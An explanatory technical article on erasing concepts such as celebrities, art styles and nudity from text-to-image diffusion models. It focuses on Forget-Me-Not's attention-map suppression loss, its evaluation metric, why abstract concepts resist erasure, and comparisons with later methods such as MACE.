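# Attention-map suppression for forgetting concepts in diffusion models, and why abstract concepts resist erasure

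## How a diffusion model turns words into images

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Much of the research on these models uses Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI released its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2022 and anyone can download and alter them. Concept erasure means changing a trained image model, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, called the target concept, such as a celebrity's face, a painter's style or nudity. Researchers also call this "forgetting" or "unlearning".

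*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed erasing a concept through the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. The paper also reported that the method struggles with abstract concepts. Explaining why requires first understanding how the words of a prompt affect the picture.

### Removing noise step by step

Most later image models build on the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. Training begins by damaging images. The program takes a training image x₀, picks a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

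x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls on a fixed schedule from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so x₁ is almost the intact image and x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and is trained to predict the added noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where θ stands for the network's weights.

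To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise and feeds the result back in. A single prediction from pure noise would give only a blur, so the program removes a little at a time, and each prediction corrects the last. Ho and colleagues took 1,000 steps per image. Later procedures need far fewer. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, used 50 with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They found that the early steps settle the large shapes, the late steps fill in texture, and the prompt has most of its effect early. When they dropped the prompt for the later steps, the images hardly changed.

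The network that predicts the noise is usually a U-Net, a stack of layers that shrinks the image to coarser and coarser grids and then enlarges it again. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made two changes that Stable Diffusion inherited. They compressed each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, ran the whole diffusion process on it, and used a decoder to turn the finished latent back into pixels. They also added cross-attention layers to the U-Net, which bring in the prompt. From here on, "image patch" means one cell of the grid on which a given layer works.

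### From the prompt to a list of vectors

A text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. According to the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the encoder splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152 and adds a start token and an end token. Stable Diffusion then pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77 tokens. The prompt "a man riding a bicycle", an example from *STEDiff* (2026), becomes a start token, five word tokens, an end token and 70 padding tokens. The encoder outputs one vector for each position.

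Each of these vectors depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, because CLIP's text encoder masks attention to later tokens. The vector for "riding" can therefore reflect "a man" but not "bicycle". The start token's vector carries no information about the prompt, since no words come before it, while the end token's vector can include information from every word. CLIP's training strengthened the end token's role as a summary of the prompt, because only its vector was compared with the image.

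Experiments show that much of a prompt's meaning ends up in the end token. *Follow the Flow* (2025) reports that SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, matched the prompt in 62% of images made from the end token alone, compared with 73% of images made from the full prompt. Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens between paired prompts such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The resulting images tended to follow the prompt that had supplied the end token, especially in shape, although some information from the other prompt's words came through.

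Padding can also carry meaning, at least in some versions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads by repeating the end token, which gives the U-Net dozens of near-copies of the most informative vector. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a training image. When they zeroed the vectors of all the prompt's words, the model still produced similar pictures, but when they zeroed the end and padding vectors instead, the pictures degraded badly. Memorised prompts are an extreme case, but this result is consistent with that of swapping the end tokens.

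*Padding Tone* (2025), by contrast, found that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL ignore padding, and attributed this to their text encoders being frozen during image training. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder was also frozen. The choice of padding token looks more important. Kim and No note that version 2.1 no longer pads with the end token, and that most of the exact memorisation disappears with this change.

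This complicates erasure, because a method that acts only on the tokens spelling "Elon Musk" leaves at least one other vector, and in version 1.4 many others, that also carry information about him.

### Cross-attention and the attention map

A cross-attention layer lets every image patch collect information from the 77 text vectors. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are matrices. Each row of Q is the query for one image patch, which the layer computes from the current noisy image. Each row of K is a token's key, and the matching row of V is that token's value. The layer computes both from the token's text vector, using a separate learned projection for each. The number d is the length of a query or key.

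The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key and yields one score for each pair of patch and token. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for that patch, so every weight is positive and each patch's weights sum to 1. If a patch has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, its weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training lowers the first score to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Any method that trains a token's weights downwards therefore shifts attention to the other tokens.

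Finally, the layer multiplies the weights by V to give each patch a weighted average of the tokens' values, then adds that average to the patch's own features.

The softmax produces a matrix with one row per patch and one column per token. In a layer that works on a 16 × 16 grid, the matrix has 256 rows and 77 columns. Each row shows how one patch divides its attention among the tokens, so a column shows how much attention each patch gives to one token. Arranging a column's 256 values on the grid produces the token's attention map, a heat map of where the token affects the image. A column need not sum to 1, so a token's map can be strong in one corner or faint everywhere. A name that the encoder splits into several tokens has several maps.

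Stable Diffusion has 16 cross-attention layers, so 50 steps of generation produce 800 of these maps for a single token, not counting the parallel "heads" that each layer divides its work into. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added the maps together into one heat map per word and checked the result against outlines they drew by hand around the objects in generated images. On realistic prompts and common kinds of object, the overlap between map and outline reached 65%. A mask covering the whole image scored 20%, and a network trained specifically to outline such objects scored 84%. So when a noun names an object, its map roughly covers that object. The outline test included only nouns, because nobody can say where the outline for a word like "running" should go. For other parts of speech, Tang and colleagues asked human raters whether the map looked right.

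### How much, and what

The attention weights determine how much a patch takes from a token. The values determine what it takes. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, showed with Google's Imagen model that one can change either without the other. They generated a picture of a lemon cake, stored its attention weights, and reused them while the values came from a prompt for a different cake. The new cake appeared in the old composition. They also multiplied a single token's map by a constant, which made a "fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy. (This scaling comes after the softmax and leaves the other maps as they were, so the weights of a patch no longer sum to 1. Scaling a map during generation and training it to be small are not quite the same operation.)

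A token can have a large attention weight without having much influence on the picture. Yi and colleagues averaged the weights over some 2,600 prompts and found that the start token, which carries no information about the prompt, receives more than 90% of the total. The words, the end token and the padding share the rest. The start token seems mainly to absorb leftover attention. An attention map is therefore good evidence of where a word affects the picture, but weaker evidence of how much.

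Newer models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers. They use joint attention, which concatenates the text tokens and image patches into one sequence and computes queries, keys and values for all of it. *Padding Tone* explains that the text vectors stay fixed throughout under cross-attention, while under joint attention the text and image keep updating each other. A word still has a column in the larger attention matrix, and later forms of attention suppression use it. However, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *EraseAnything++* that erasure methods written for cross-attention layers do not transfer directly.

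### Guidance, textual inversion and LoRA

Three standard techniques recur in work on erasure.

Guidance makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the usual form, in which one network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅. The program then amplifies the difference between the two predictions: ε(∅) + w · (ε(prompt) − ε(∅)), with w above 1. Reversing the sign of the difference steers the picture away from the prompt.

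Textual inversion finds a "word" for something that is hard to describe. Given a few example images, it adjusts the embedding of one artificial token, without changing the model's weights, until prompts containing that token reproduce what the images show. Erasure methods can use this token to specify a target that has no name. Textual inversion can also test whether a model still retains a concept after erasure.

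LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a large model using fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 correction needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million, so developers can distribute it as a small separate file.

### Why developers erase after training

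Image models learn from billions of captioned pictures, most of them collected from the web with little human checking. Zhang and colleagues note that these pictures include the likenesses of real people, copyrighted characters and artworks, and harmful material such as sexual and violent images. Complaints about any of these usually reach the developer after the model is finished.

One remedy is to filter the data and train again. This requires finding every picture of the target among billions, including those whose captions never mention it, and paying for a second training run. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest earlier diffusion models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor of the time. The next complaint would mean repeating the process. Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Fan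 and colleagues judged that this was expensive and noticeably hurt the model. Screening finished images with a separate safety checker costs much less, but users who run the model on their own computers can switch the checker off.

Erasure changes the model itself, and there are several main methods besides attention suppression. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) uses negative guidance. It fine-tunes the model so that a prompt naming the target produces the noise prediction that guidance away from the target would have given. Concept ablation trains the model to generate a replacement, called the anchor concept, when a prompt names the target. The anchor is often a broader category, such as "a cat" for "a grumpy cat". UCE (Unified Concept Editing) requires no training and uses a closed-form formula to calculate new weights for the cross-attention projections.

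The remaining method leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes during image generation. In the workshop version of *Forget-Me-Not*, for example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the attention weights on "Elon Musk" to zero, and the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" produced a picture of some other man. The suppression lasts only while whoever runs the model keeps it switched on. Forget-Me-Not's training objective builds the same suppression into the model's weights.

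## Forget-Me-Not: training the attention map towards zero

When Zhang and colleagues zeroed the attention to Elon Musk's name, the model drew a middle-aged man in his place. They call this man the model's "natural fallback", and they built Forget-Me-Not on this effect. If taking attention away from a name removes the person and leaves a plausible picture, training can make the change permanent without anyone choosing a replacement.

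According to Zhang and colleagues, the model generates a man rather than a woman or a bicycle because tokens exchange information in the text encoder, which lets some of the name's meaning survive in the other tokens. Each CLIP token draws only on the tokens before it, so whatever survives must be in the end token and the padding.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, found the same problem with glasses. Stable Diffusion tends to draw glasses when the prompt is "a man without glasses". The glasses remained when Li and colleagues replaced the text vector for "glasses" with zeros, and also when they zeroed only the end and padding vectors. Zeroing both removed the glasses but often changed other things in the picture. The stranger who replaces Musk therefore probably comes from what the end token still encodes about Musk, which is that he is a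 man of a certain age, but not what his face looks like. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes the model as reverting to its pretrained behaviour once it ignores the target. This makes the fallback sound more neutral than it is, because the result depends on how much information about the target remains in the other tokens.

Forget-Me-Not exists as an early draft, a 2023 preprint, a July 2023 code release and a revised 2024 workshop paper. The central training loop hardly changed between them, but the claims and evidence did, and some of those changes are relevant to erasing abstract concepts.

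### The training loop

Training needs a few reference images of the target, either real photographs or pictures generated by the model, and a prompt that names it. The program records which positions in the token sequence spell the name. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a reference image x₀, a random step t and random noise ε, and mix them into a noisy image x_t with the usual formula.
2. Run the U-Net once on x_t together with the prompt.
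3. Collect the attention weights from all 16 cross-attention layers.
4. Take the columns that belong to the target's tokens, square every weight in them, and add up the squares.
5. Adjust the U-Net's weights by gradient descent so that this sum gets smaller.

The sum in step 4 is the attention resteering loss:

L = Σ (over layers) Σ (over patches p) Σ (over target tokens k) A[p, k]²

A[p, k] is the share of its attention that patch p gives to token k.

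The reference images matter because a patch's query comes from the image. Noisy photographs of Musk produce queries like those that arise while the model is drawing Musk, and training should reduce the attention between those queries and his name.

The U-Net still predicts the noise in step 2, but the loss doesn't use this prediction. In the early draft, Zhang and colleagues stress that attention weights alone are enough to fine-tune a diffusion model. However, the loss has no term that preserves image quality or protects other concepts. It also doesn't indicate when to stop training. The pseudocode in the preprint loops until "Concept forgotten" but includes no test for that condition. The workshop paper instead uses a fixed number of steps chosen by the user, who risks leaving the target in place with too few steps and damaging everything else with too many.

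The text encoder stays frozen during training. Within a cross-attention layer, the query and key projections determine the attention map, and the value projection plays no part in it. The loss therefore affects a layer's value projection only indirectly, through the features that the layer passes to later ones, and it has no effect on the value projection in the last layer. Training reduces how much a patch takes from the name, but has little direct effect on what the name would supply to a patch that did attend to it.

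### One patch and four tokens

An example with one patch and four tokens shows what the loss does and what it leaves out. Suppose the patch has scores of 2 for the start token, 1 for "photo", 2 for "Musk" and 1 for the end token, and training lowers the score for "Musk" to −1.

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 0.366 | 2 | 0.560 |
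| "photo" | 1 | 0.134 | 1 | 0.206 |
| "Musk" | 2 | 0.366 | −1 | 0.028 |
| end | 1 | 0.134 | 1 | 0.206 |

The loss is the square of the weight on "Musk". It falls from 0.134 to 0.0008, a reduction of more than 99%, so by this measure the erasure is almost complete. But the end token also encodes the name, and the patch's weight on it has risen by half.

The gradient adds to this. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of "Musk" is 2a²(1 − a), where a is the weight on "Musk". At the start this is 0.170. The derivatives for the other three scores are negative (−0.036 for the end token), so gradient descent raises those scores while lowering the score of "Musk". Raising the other scores reduces the weight on "Musk" just as well as lowering its own score, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 5, 4, 2 and 4 produce the same weights as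 2, 1, −1 and 1.

When the weight on "Musk" has fallen to 0.028, the derivative is 0.0015, about a hundredth of its initial value. Squaring the weights concentrates training on patches that attend strongly to the name. Weights that are small everywhere produce little gradient, which is one reason diffuse maps are hard to suppress.

In one respect, the method works better in real layers than in this example. The attention that "Musk" loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, so in a real layer most of it goes to the dominant, uninformative start token. The example also holds the end token's score fixed. In a real layer, one projection computes every key, so a change aimed at "Musk" will also shift the end token's score by an amount the loss does not control.

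The public code has an option for this, `use_pooler`, which adds the end token to the loss, according to the documentation by Zhang and colleagues. The documentation does not say when to use it. The option has an obvious drawback, because the end token summarises the whole prompt. When Yi and colleagues replaced this token with random noise and left the words intact, the model no longer produced meaningful images.

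Stable Diffusion 1.4 complicates this further by filling the rest of the sequence with copies of the end token. Li and colleagues replaced the prompt's words with one of these copies, chosen at random, and got a picture with much the same content. The copies share a key projection with the first end token, so training that lowers attention to one should lower attention to the others too, but perhaps unevenly. *STEDiff* reports that the copies grow less similar to the first end token further along the sequence, and that the similarity drops faster for complex prompts.

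### A second loss, on the picture itself

In the workshop paper, Zhang and colleagues added the visual denoising loss, which works on images rather than attention maps. Its training data are generated using the method from the zeroed-attention experiment. The program generates a picture of the target, x₀, and then a counterpart, x̃₀, with attention to the target set to zero. The two pictures share most of their composition and differ mainly in who or what they show.

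Training adds noise ε to x₀ and has the network predict it. From that prediction ε_θ the program works out what the clean picture would be:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

The loss is the mean squared difference between x̂₀ and the counterpart x̃₀. Rearranging the formula shows what this asks of the network. The loss is zero when the network's prediction equals

ε + √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · (x₀ − x̃₀)

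This is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. The network learns to remove whatever distinguishes Musk from the stranger as if it were noise.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using either loss alone or both together. The attention resteering loss is more convenient because it needs no paired images. The visual denoising loss concentrates on the main subject because the backgrounds of the paired images match. This loss also makes Forget-Me-Not more like concept ablation than the workshop paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues criticise rival methods for overwriting a target with a replacement, but a model trained on x̃₀ also learns a replacement, though the model generates it instead of a user naming it.

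The workshop paper does not report which results used this second loss. Its Memorization Scores, a measure of forgetting described below, must come from attention suppression alone, because they are identical to those in the preprint, which has only the attention loss. Zhang and colleagues last updated the public code in July 2023, and its documentation also describes only the attention loss. Groups that later tested Forget-Me-Not with that code most likely tested the older, attention-only version.

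### When the target has no name

Some targets are hard to describe in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a style known only from one image. For these, Forget-Me-Not has an optional first stage called concept inversion, which uses textual inversion to find artificial tokens for the target. The program then puts these tokens in a prompt and applies the attention resteering loss to their columns. According to the code's documentation, the outcome depends on the wording of the prompt, the tokens used to start the search and the number of artificial tokens.

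Inversion can also help when the concept already has a name. The name "Elon Musk" is associated with more than a face, and training on its tokens distorted other features of the pictures. With inverted tokens, the model kept more of the original poses and details, both for Musk and for "a photo of a man". For more precision, the documentation also suggests outlining the face in each reference image and counting only the attention weights of the patches inside the outline.

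The result was the opposite for "airplane". Training on the plain word erased the target, but training on inverted tokens with the same settings failed. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues guess that suppressing attention to the inverted tokens quickly breaks the model's ability to generate images. The workshop paper reports the failure but omits this guess. The published comparisons of inversion with plain text cover only Musk and the airplane, a famous face and a common object, so they provide little evidence about nameless styles, the case that motivated the technique.

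### What the pictures showed

Forget-Me-Not's most quoted result is its speed. Zhang and colleagues report that some concepts, Musk among them, took as few as 35 training steps to erase, or about 30 seconds. By comparison, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained ESD for 1,000 steps to erase an artist's style. But 35 steps is a best case, and in the workshop paper's comparison of training settings, runs go up to 350 steps for broccoli and 550 for Van Gogh.

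Zhang and colleagues compared tuning only the cross-attention layers with tuning the whole U-Net. Both could erase the target, but tuning the whole U-Net broke the model's general ability in fewer steps. When the target was broccoli, the model collapsed before the target was erased. This fits the design of the loss. If every layer can change, the optimiser can shrink the target's attention weights by altering features that the model uses to draw everything else, and nothing in the loss discourages this.

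Zhang and colleagues erased Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from one model, then tested it on "man", "woman", Bill Gates and Emma Watson. It could still generate all four, with slight changes of pose and style for "man" and Bill Gates. They concluded that the method probably affects close neighbours of the target more than distant concepts. After they erased Van Gogh or Picasso, the prompt for a dog in that painter's style produced a painting in a new style. They also trained on eight generated pictures for "a photo of naked". Afterwards the same prompt produced clothed people in some cases, a group of smiling women in another, and a scene with nobody in it in another. What the model generates in place of an erased concept is evidently not always as close to the original as the stranger it generated in place of Musk.

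The workshop paper also compares Forget-Me-Not with two other methods on a French horn. After each method had erased the horn, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for a violin. ESD had damaged the violin along with the horn. Concept ablation, the method from *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2023), needs an anchor concept, and they chose "instrument". Stable Diffusion mostly draws violins for that word, so the horn turned into something like a violin. Forget-Me-Not removed the horn's features and left the violin alone. The comparison shows how a poorly chosen anchor can give a bad result. But it covers only one pair of instruments in one figure, and concept ablation might have done better with a different anchor.

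Zhang and colleagues argue that concept ablation has particular trouble with abstract concepts, for which a suitable anchor is hard to define. Forget-Me-Not avoids that problem, but it still needs tokens whose attention it can lower.

### Correcting a concept

When a prompt has several meanings, Forget-Me-Not can suppress the dominant one so that others appear. Zhang and colleagues call this concept correction. Stable Diffusion draws Daniel Craig when asked for "James Bond", but after they trained it to forget Craig in that role, other Bond actors appeared. Forgetting the actress Liu Yifei had a similar effect on posters for *Mulan*. For "a photo of mango", the model kept producing dogs, apparently because Mango is a popular pet name and owners post photographs of their pets. Steering the model away from "dog" or "animal" still left cats and dogs in the pictures, but Forget-Me-Not brought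 back the fruit.

It works because the loss depends on the reference images as well as on the words. A patch's score for "mango" comes from multiplying the token's key by the patch's query, and pictures of dogs produce different queries from pictures of fruit. Training on dogs therefore mainly lowers the scores of dog-like patches. The model can still draw the fruit if the scores of fruit-like patches do not fall too, but the loss does not guarantee this. In the early draft, Zhang and colleagues tried the word "apple" with pictures of the fruit as references. The model then drew something like an orange in one picture and the Apple company's logo in another.

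So the method can weaken one association of a word and leave others intact, provided that the associations look different. This selectivity is a strength, but the method may have difficulty with any target whose reference images have little in common, because the queries those images produce would also have little in common.

### The Memorization Score

To put a number on forgetting, Zhang and colleagues devised the Memorization Score. It uses textual inversion as a probe, in four stages:

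1. Collect a small set of pictures of the concept.
2. Run textual inversion on them twice, once with the original model and once with the model after erasure. Each run yields an artificial token.
3. Pass each artificial token through the text encoder and keep only the vector at the end token. Do the same with an anchor prompt, such as "Elon Musk". (This "anchor" is a point of reference, unrelated to the anchor concept of concept ablation.)
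4. Compute the cosine similarity between the anchor prompt's vector and each of the other two. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

The more the similarity drops after erasure, the more Zhang and colleagues consider the concept forgotten. Textual inversion gives a slightly different token each time, so in the preprint they averaged over five runs. The workshop paper adds CLIP scores, which measure how well generated pictures match their prompt.

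| Concept | Memorization Score before | After | Drop | CLIP score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.095 | 0.308 | 0.285 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.073 | 0.312 | 0.310 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 | 0.129 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 | 0.069 | 0.275 | 0.266 |
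| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.232 | 0.274 | 0.233 |

All seven Memorization Scores fall, but a lower score does not show whether the model has lost a concept or only the link between the concept and its name. The text encoder never changes, so the vector for "Elon Musk" stays the same and only the artificial token found by textual inversion moves. If the model can still draw Musk perfectly well but no longer does so when given his name, textual inversion will find another token that brings him back, further from the name, and the score will drop. If the model can no longer draw his face, textual inversion will find a token that reproduces it badly. That token is also likely to be further from the name, which would lower the score too. Telling these cases apart would require looking at the pictures generated from the new token, which the score does not take into account.

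The concept "zebra" illustrates the problem. Its Memorization Score fell by 0.073 after erasure, but its CLIP score went from 0.312 to 0.310, meaning the pictures matched the prompt about as well as before.

The score also seems to depend heavily on the details of the run. In the early draft, Musk's score fell from 0.863 to 0.585 and Mickey Mouse's from 0.925 to 0.898, so Musk's drop was about ten times as large. In the preprint, Mickey Mouse has the larger drop. Comparisons between concepts on this measure deserve caution, as do single scores reported without a margin of error.

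Weakening the link between a word and its images counts as forgetting under Zhang and colleagues' later definitions. In the preprint, they define concept forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content, and in the workshop paper as weakening the correlation between a concept and its expected appearance. This might satisfy a company that lets customers type prompts into a website. A developer who releases the weights has more to worry about, because anyone can then run textual inversion on the model. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues hold a rival approach, deleting the target's tokens from the vocabulary, to a stricter standard. They reject it because inversion can recover the concept, which means the model hasn't really forgotten it.

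Later work suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) separates methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to generate it. The paper does not test Forget-Me-Not, but it does test the version of ESD that tunes only the cross-attention layers. A classifier found the target concept in 3.6% of that model's images when the prompt used the concept's name, and in 65.9% when it used a token found by textual inversion. An attention-based method that trains the same layers with a loss that barely affects the values would plausibly behave similarly.

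### The stated limitation

Zhang and colleagues write that the method does well on concrete concepts but "faces challenges in identifying and forgetting abstract concepts". They add that success may require manual work, such as tuning the settings for each concept. Both sentences appear almost word for word in the early draft, the preprint and the workshop paper. None of the three versions includes an example of a failure, a measurement of it or a definition of "abstract".

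The claim looks odd next to the table. Van Gogh, the only style there, has the largest drop on both measures, although Apple's Memorization Score fell a little more as a share of its starting value. In the early draft's shorter table, the only style, Picasso, also has the largest drop, from 0.956 to 0.589. Yet the preprint describes both styles and brands as abstract, and Google, a brand, has the third-largest drop in Memorization Score of the seven concepts.

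Changes to the test set suggest a possible explanation. For the early draft, Zhang and colleagues assembled ConceptBench, a benchmark with six categories: person, animation, animal, plant, style and relation. They included the last two specifically to cover abstract concepts. In the preprint, ConceptBench has only three categories (identity, object and style), and the workshop paper does not mention it by name. No published table gives a score for a relation. The sentence about abstract concepts dates from the draft that still included relations. It may well refer to a failure on relations, such as one object standing on another, and have little to do with styles. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that Van Gogh was hard to erase.

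It is equally possible that the score overstates how well the method forgets styles. Textual inversion may find many tokens that reproduce a painter's style, some of them far from the painter's name. If so, a small change to the model could greatly change which token it finds. Seven concepts are too few to tell. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) later tested the method on styles at a much larger scale.

### Tests by other groups

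Other researchers have had much less success with Forget-Me-Not, even on concrete objects. *MACE* (2024), the paper on a later method, reports a test on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection that includes airplanes, birds and cats. For each erasure method, the team trained ten models to forget one class each, then generated 200 pictures of each model's target class. CLIP then classified the pictures. It recognised the target in 98.63% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 96.96% after Forget-Me-Not. Recognition of the nine classes that should have survived fell slightly more, from 98.63% to 96.73%. When airplanes were the target, Forget-Me-Not made them marginally easier to recognise. ESD, in the version that also tunes layers outside cross-attention, reduced recognition of the target to 18.27%.

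Forget-Me-Not did somewhat better at erasing nudity. The same team erased four words, including "nudity" and "naked", and generated images from 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate content. A detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 424 after Forget-Me-Not and 123 after ESD.

Forget-Me-Not had little effect on objects in the MACE team's test, although Zhang and colleagues' own pictures show such objects erased. The MACE team ran each rival method with its recommended settings, but the documentation for Forget-Me-Not advises tuning the number of steps and the learning rate for every concept, so fixed settings may have stopped the training too early. The model may also matter. Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, while the MACE team used version 1.4, where dozens of padding tokens repeat the end token's summary of the prompt. Suppressing attention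 to the word "airplane" alone leaves those tokens in place. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately, but concept ablation did just as badly in the same test, which suggests that the settings were at least part of the cause.

Tests on celebrities found different kinds of failure. The MACE paper reports that Forget-Me-Not erased few of its targets when there were many, and therefore did little harm to the people it was supposed to keep. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports heavy harm to the people to be kept. With ten celebrities to erase, a classifier still recognised the targets in 44.9% of pictures and the people to be kept in 66.4%. With a hundred, the figures were 51.5% and 49.2%, so the targets were slightly more recognisable than the people to be kept.

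## Later forms of attention suppression

The attention resteering loss shrinks the target's attention map, but it doesn't protect other concepts or address the traces of the target's name that other tokens carry. Later methods keep this loss in some form and add other components. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey, says that one such method, DUGE, combines attention suppression, retention and regularisation. The methods below follow the same pattern, and each addition works better for some kinds of target than for others.

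### MACE: attention inside an outline

*MACE*, short for mass concept erasure, erases up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It begins with the traces. When the MACE team replaced the text vector for "puppy" with that of the end token, the model still drew a puppy. The method therefore recalculates the key and value projections so that the words around a target stop carrying it. Take a prompt that contains "airplane", and the same prompt with "sky" in its place. The new key projection W′ should give each surrounding word in the first prompt the key that the old projection W gave it in the second:

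minimise Σ ‖W′e_f − We_g‖² + λ Σ ‖W′e_p − We_p‖²

Here e_f is a surrounding word's vector in the airplane prompt, e_g is the same word's vector in the sky prompt, and the vectors e_p come from ordinary captions whose keys should stay as they are. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula solves it without training. Words before "airplane" have the same CLIP vector in both prompts, so the edit matters only for the words after it.

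Attention suppression comes next. The program generates eight pictures of the target and outlines the target in each with Grounded-SAM, a tool that finds and traces whatever a phrase describes. The loss is

L = Σ (over layers) Σ (over target tokens) ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A is the token's attention map, M is a mask with 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies them cell by cell. This is Forget-Me-Not's sum of squares, restricted to the patches that show the target. Training takes 50 steps per concept and adjusts only the key and value projections, through a separate LoRA module for each concept. A second least-squares fit then merges the modules, because averaging them would make them interfere.

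MACE samples most of its training timesteps from between t = 200 and t = 400 out of 1,000, late in image generation. It argues that the early steps produce a vague face that could still become anyone, so training on them to forget Bill Clinton would also harm images of Bill Murray. This schedule cannot fully isolate the early steps from the change, because a layer computes a token's key from the text alone, and a changed key therefore applies at every step. The schedule only controls which queries are used in training.

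Before erasure, a classifier recognised 96.48% of pictures of 100 celebrities to be erased and 93.88% of pictures of 100 others to be kept. After MACE, it recognised 4.31% and 84.56%. The first closed-form edit alone left 67.79% of the pictures of celebrities to be erased recognisable, so most of the erasing happens in the LoRA stage. Without the schedule, the classifier recognised only 61.78% of the pictures of celebrities to be kept.

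MACE also reports results from training only one of the two projections. The classifier recognised 12.72% of the target concepts' pictures and 80.54% of the others when only the keys were trained, compared with 0.77% and 38.65% when only the values were trained. An attention loss affects the values only indirectly, but changing them evidently erases a great deal, with little discrimination between the targets and other concepts.

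On the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where Forget-Me-Not had almost no effect, MACE cut recognition of the target to 8.49% and kept recognition of the other classes at 97.35%. Prompts that used a synonym produced the target in 10.53% of pictures, compared with 82.56% after Forget-Me-Not. For nudity, a detector found 111 exposed body parts in the edited model's pictures, down from 743.

### Erasing related concepts together

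MACE needs one LoRA module per concept, and the damage to the model accumulates as more concepts are erased. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that a model made to forget more and more celebrities gradually loses the ability to draw a person at all. Their method, also for Stable Diffusion 1.4, sorts the targets into groups and uses a language model to name each group's parent concept, such as "bird" for jay, macaw and bald eagle. All targets in a group share one LoRA module.

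Tu and colleagues keep MACE's masked attention loss and add ordinary denoising for the rest of the picture:

L = ‖A ⊙ M‖² + 0.1 · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (ε − ε_θ)‖²

The second term is the model's original training loss, applied only outside the outline. It trains the network to keep drawing the branch and the sky while it forgets the macaw.

Tu and colleagues protect the parent concept by changing LoRA itself. For a text vector h, the LoRA correction is ABh, where A and B are its two thin matrices (A is not an attention map here). They choose B so that its rows are at right angles to the main directions of the text vectors for "bird", freeze it, and train only A. For those vectors, Bh and therefore ABh stay close to zero, however A is trained. The erasure can therefore use only what distinguishes a macaw from birds in general.

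In their main test, Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four words for nudity from one model:

| Method | Celebrities erased | Objects erased | Celebrities kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *MACE* | 6.25% | 9.17% | 78.50% | 50.63% |
| Tu and colleagues | 7.50% | 4.17% | 83.38% | 65.00% |

Each figure is the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the person or object. In the Forget-Me-Not row, the model had collapsed and produced noise whatever the prompt. Tu and colleagues ran the method with its original settings and picked a different target at each training step. But the same loss had barely any effect in the MACE team's tests.

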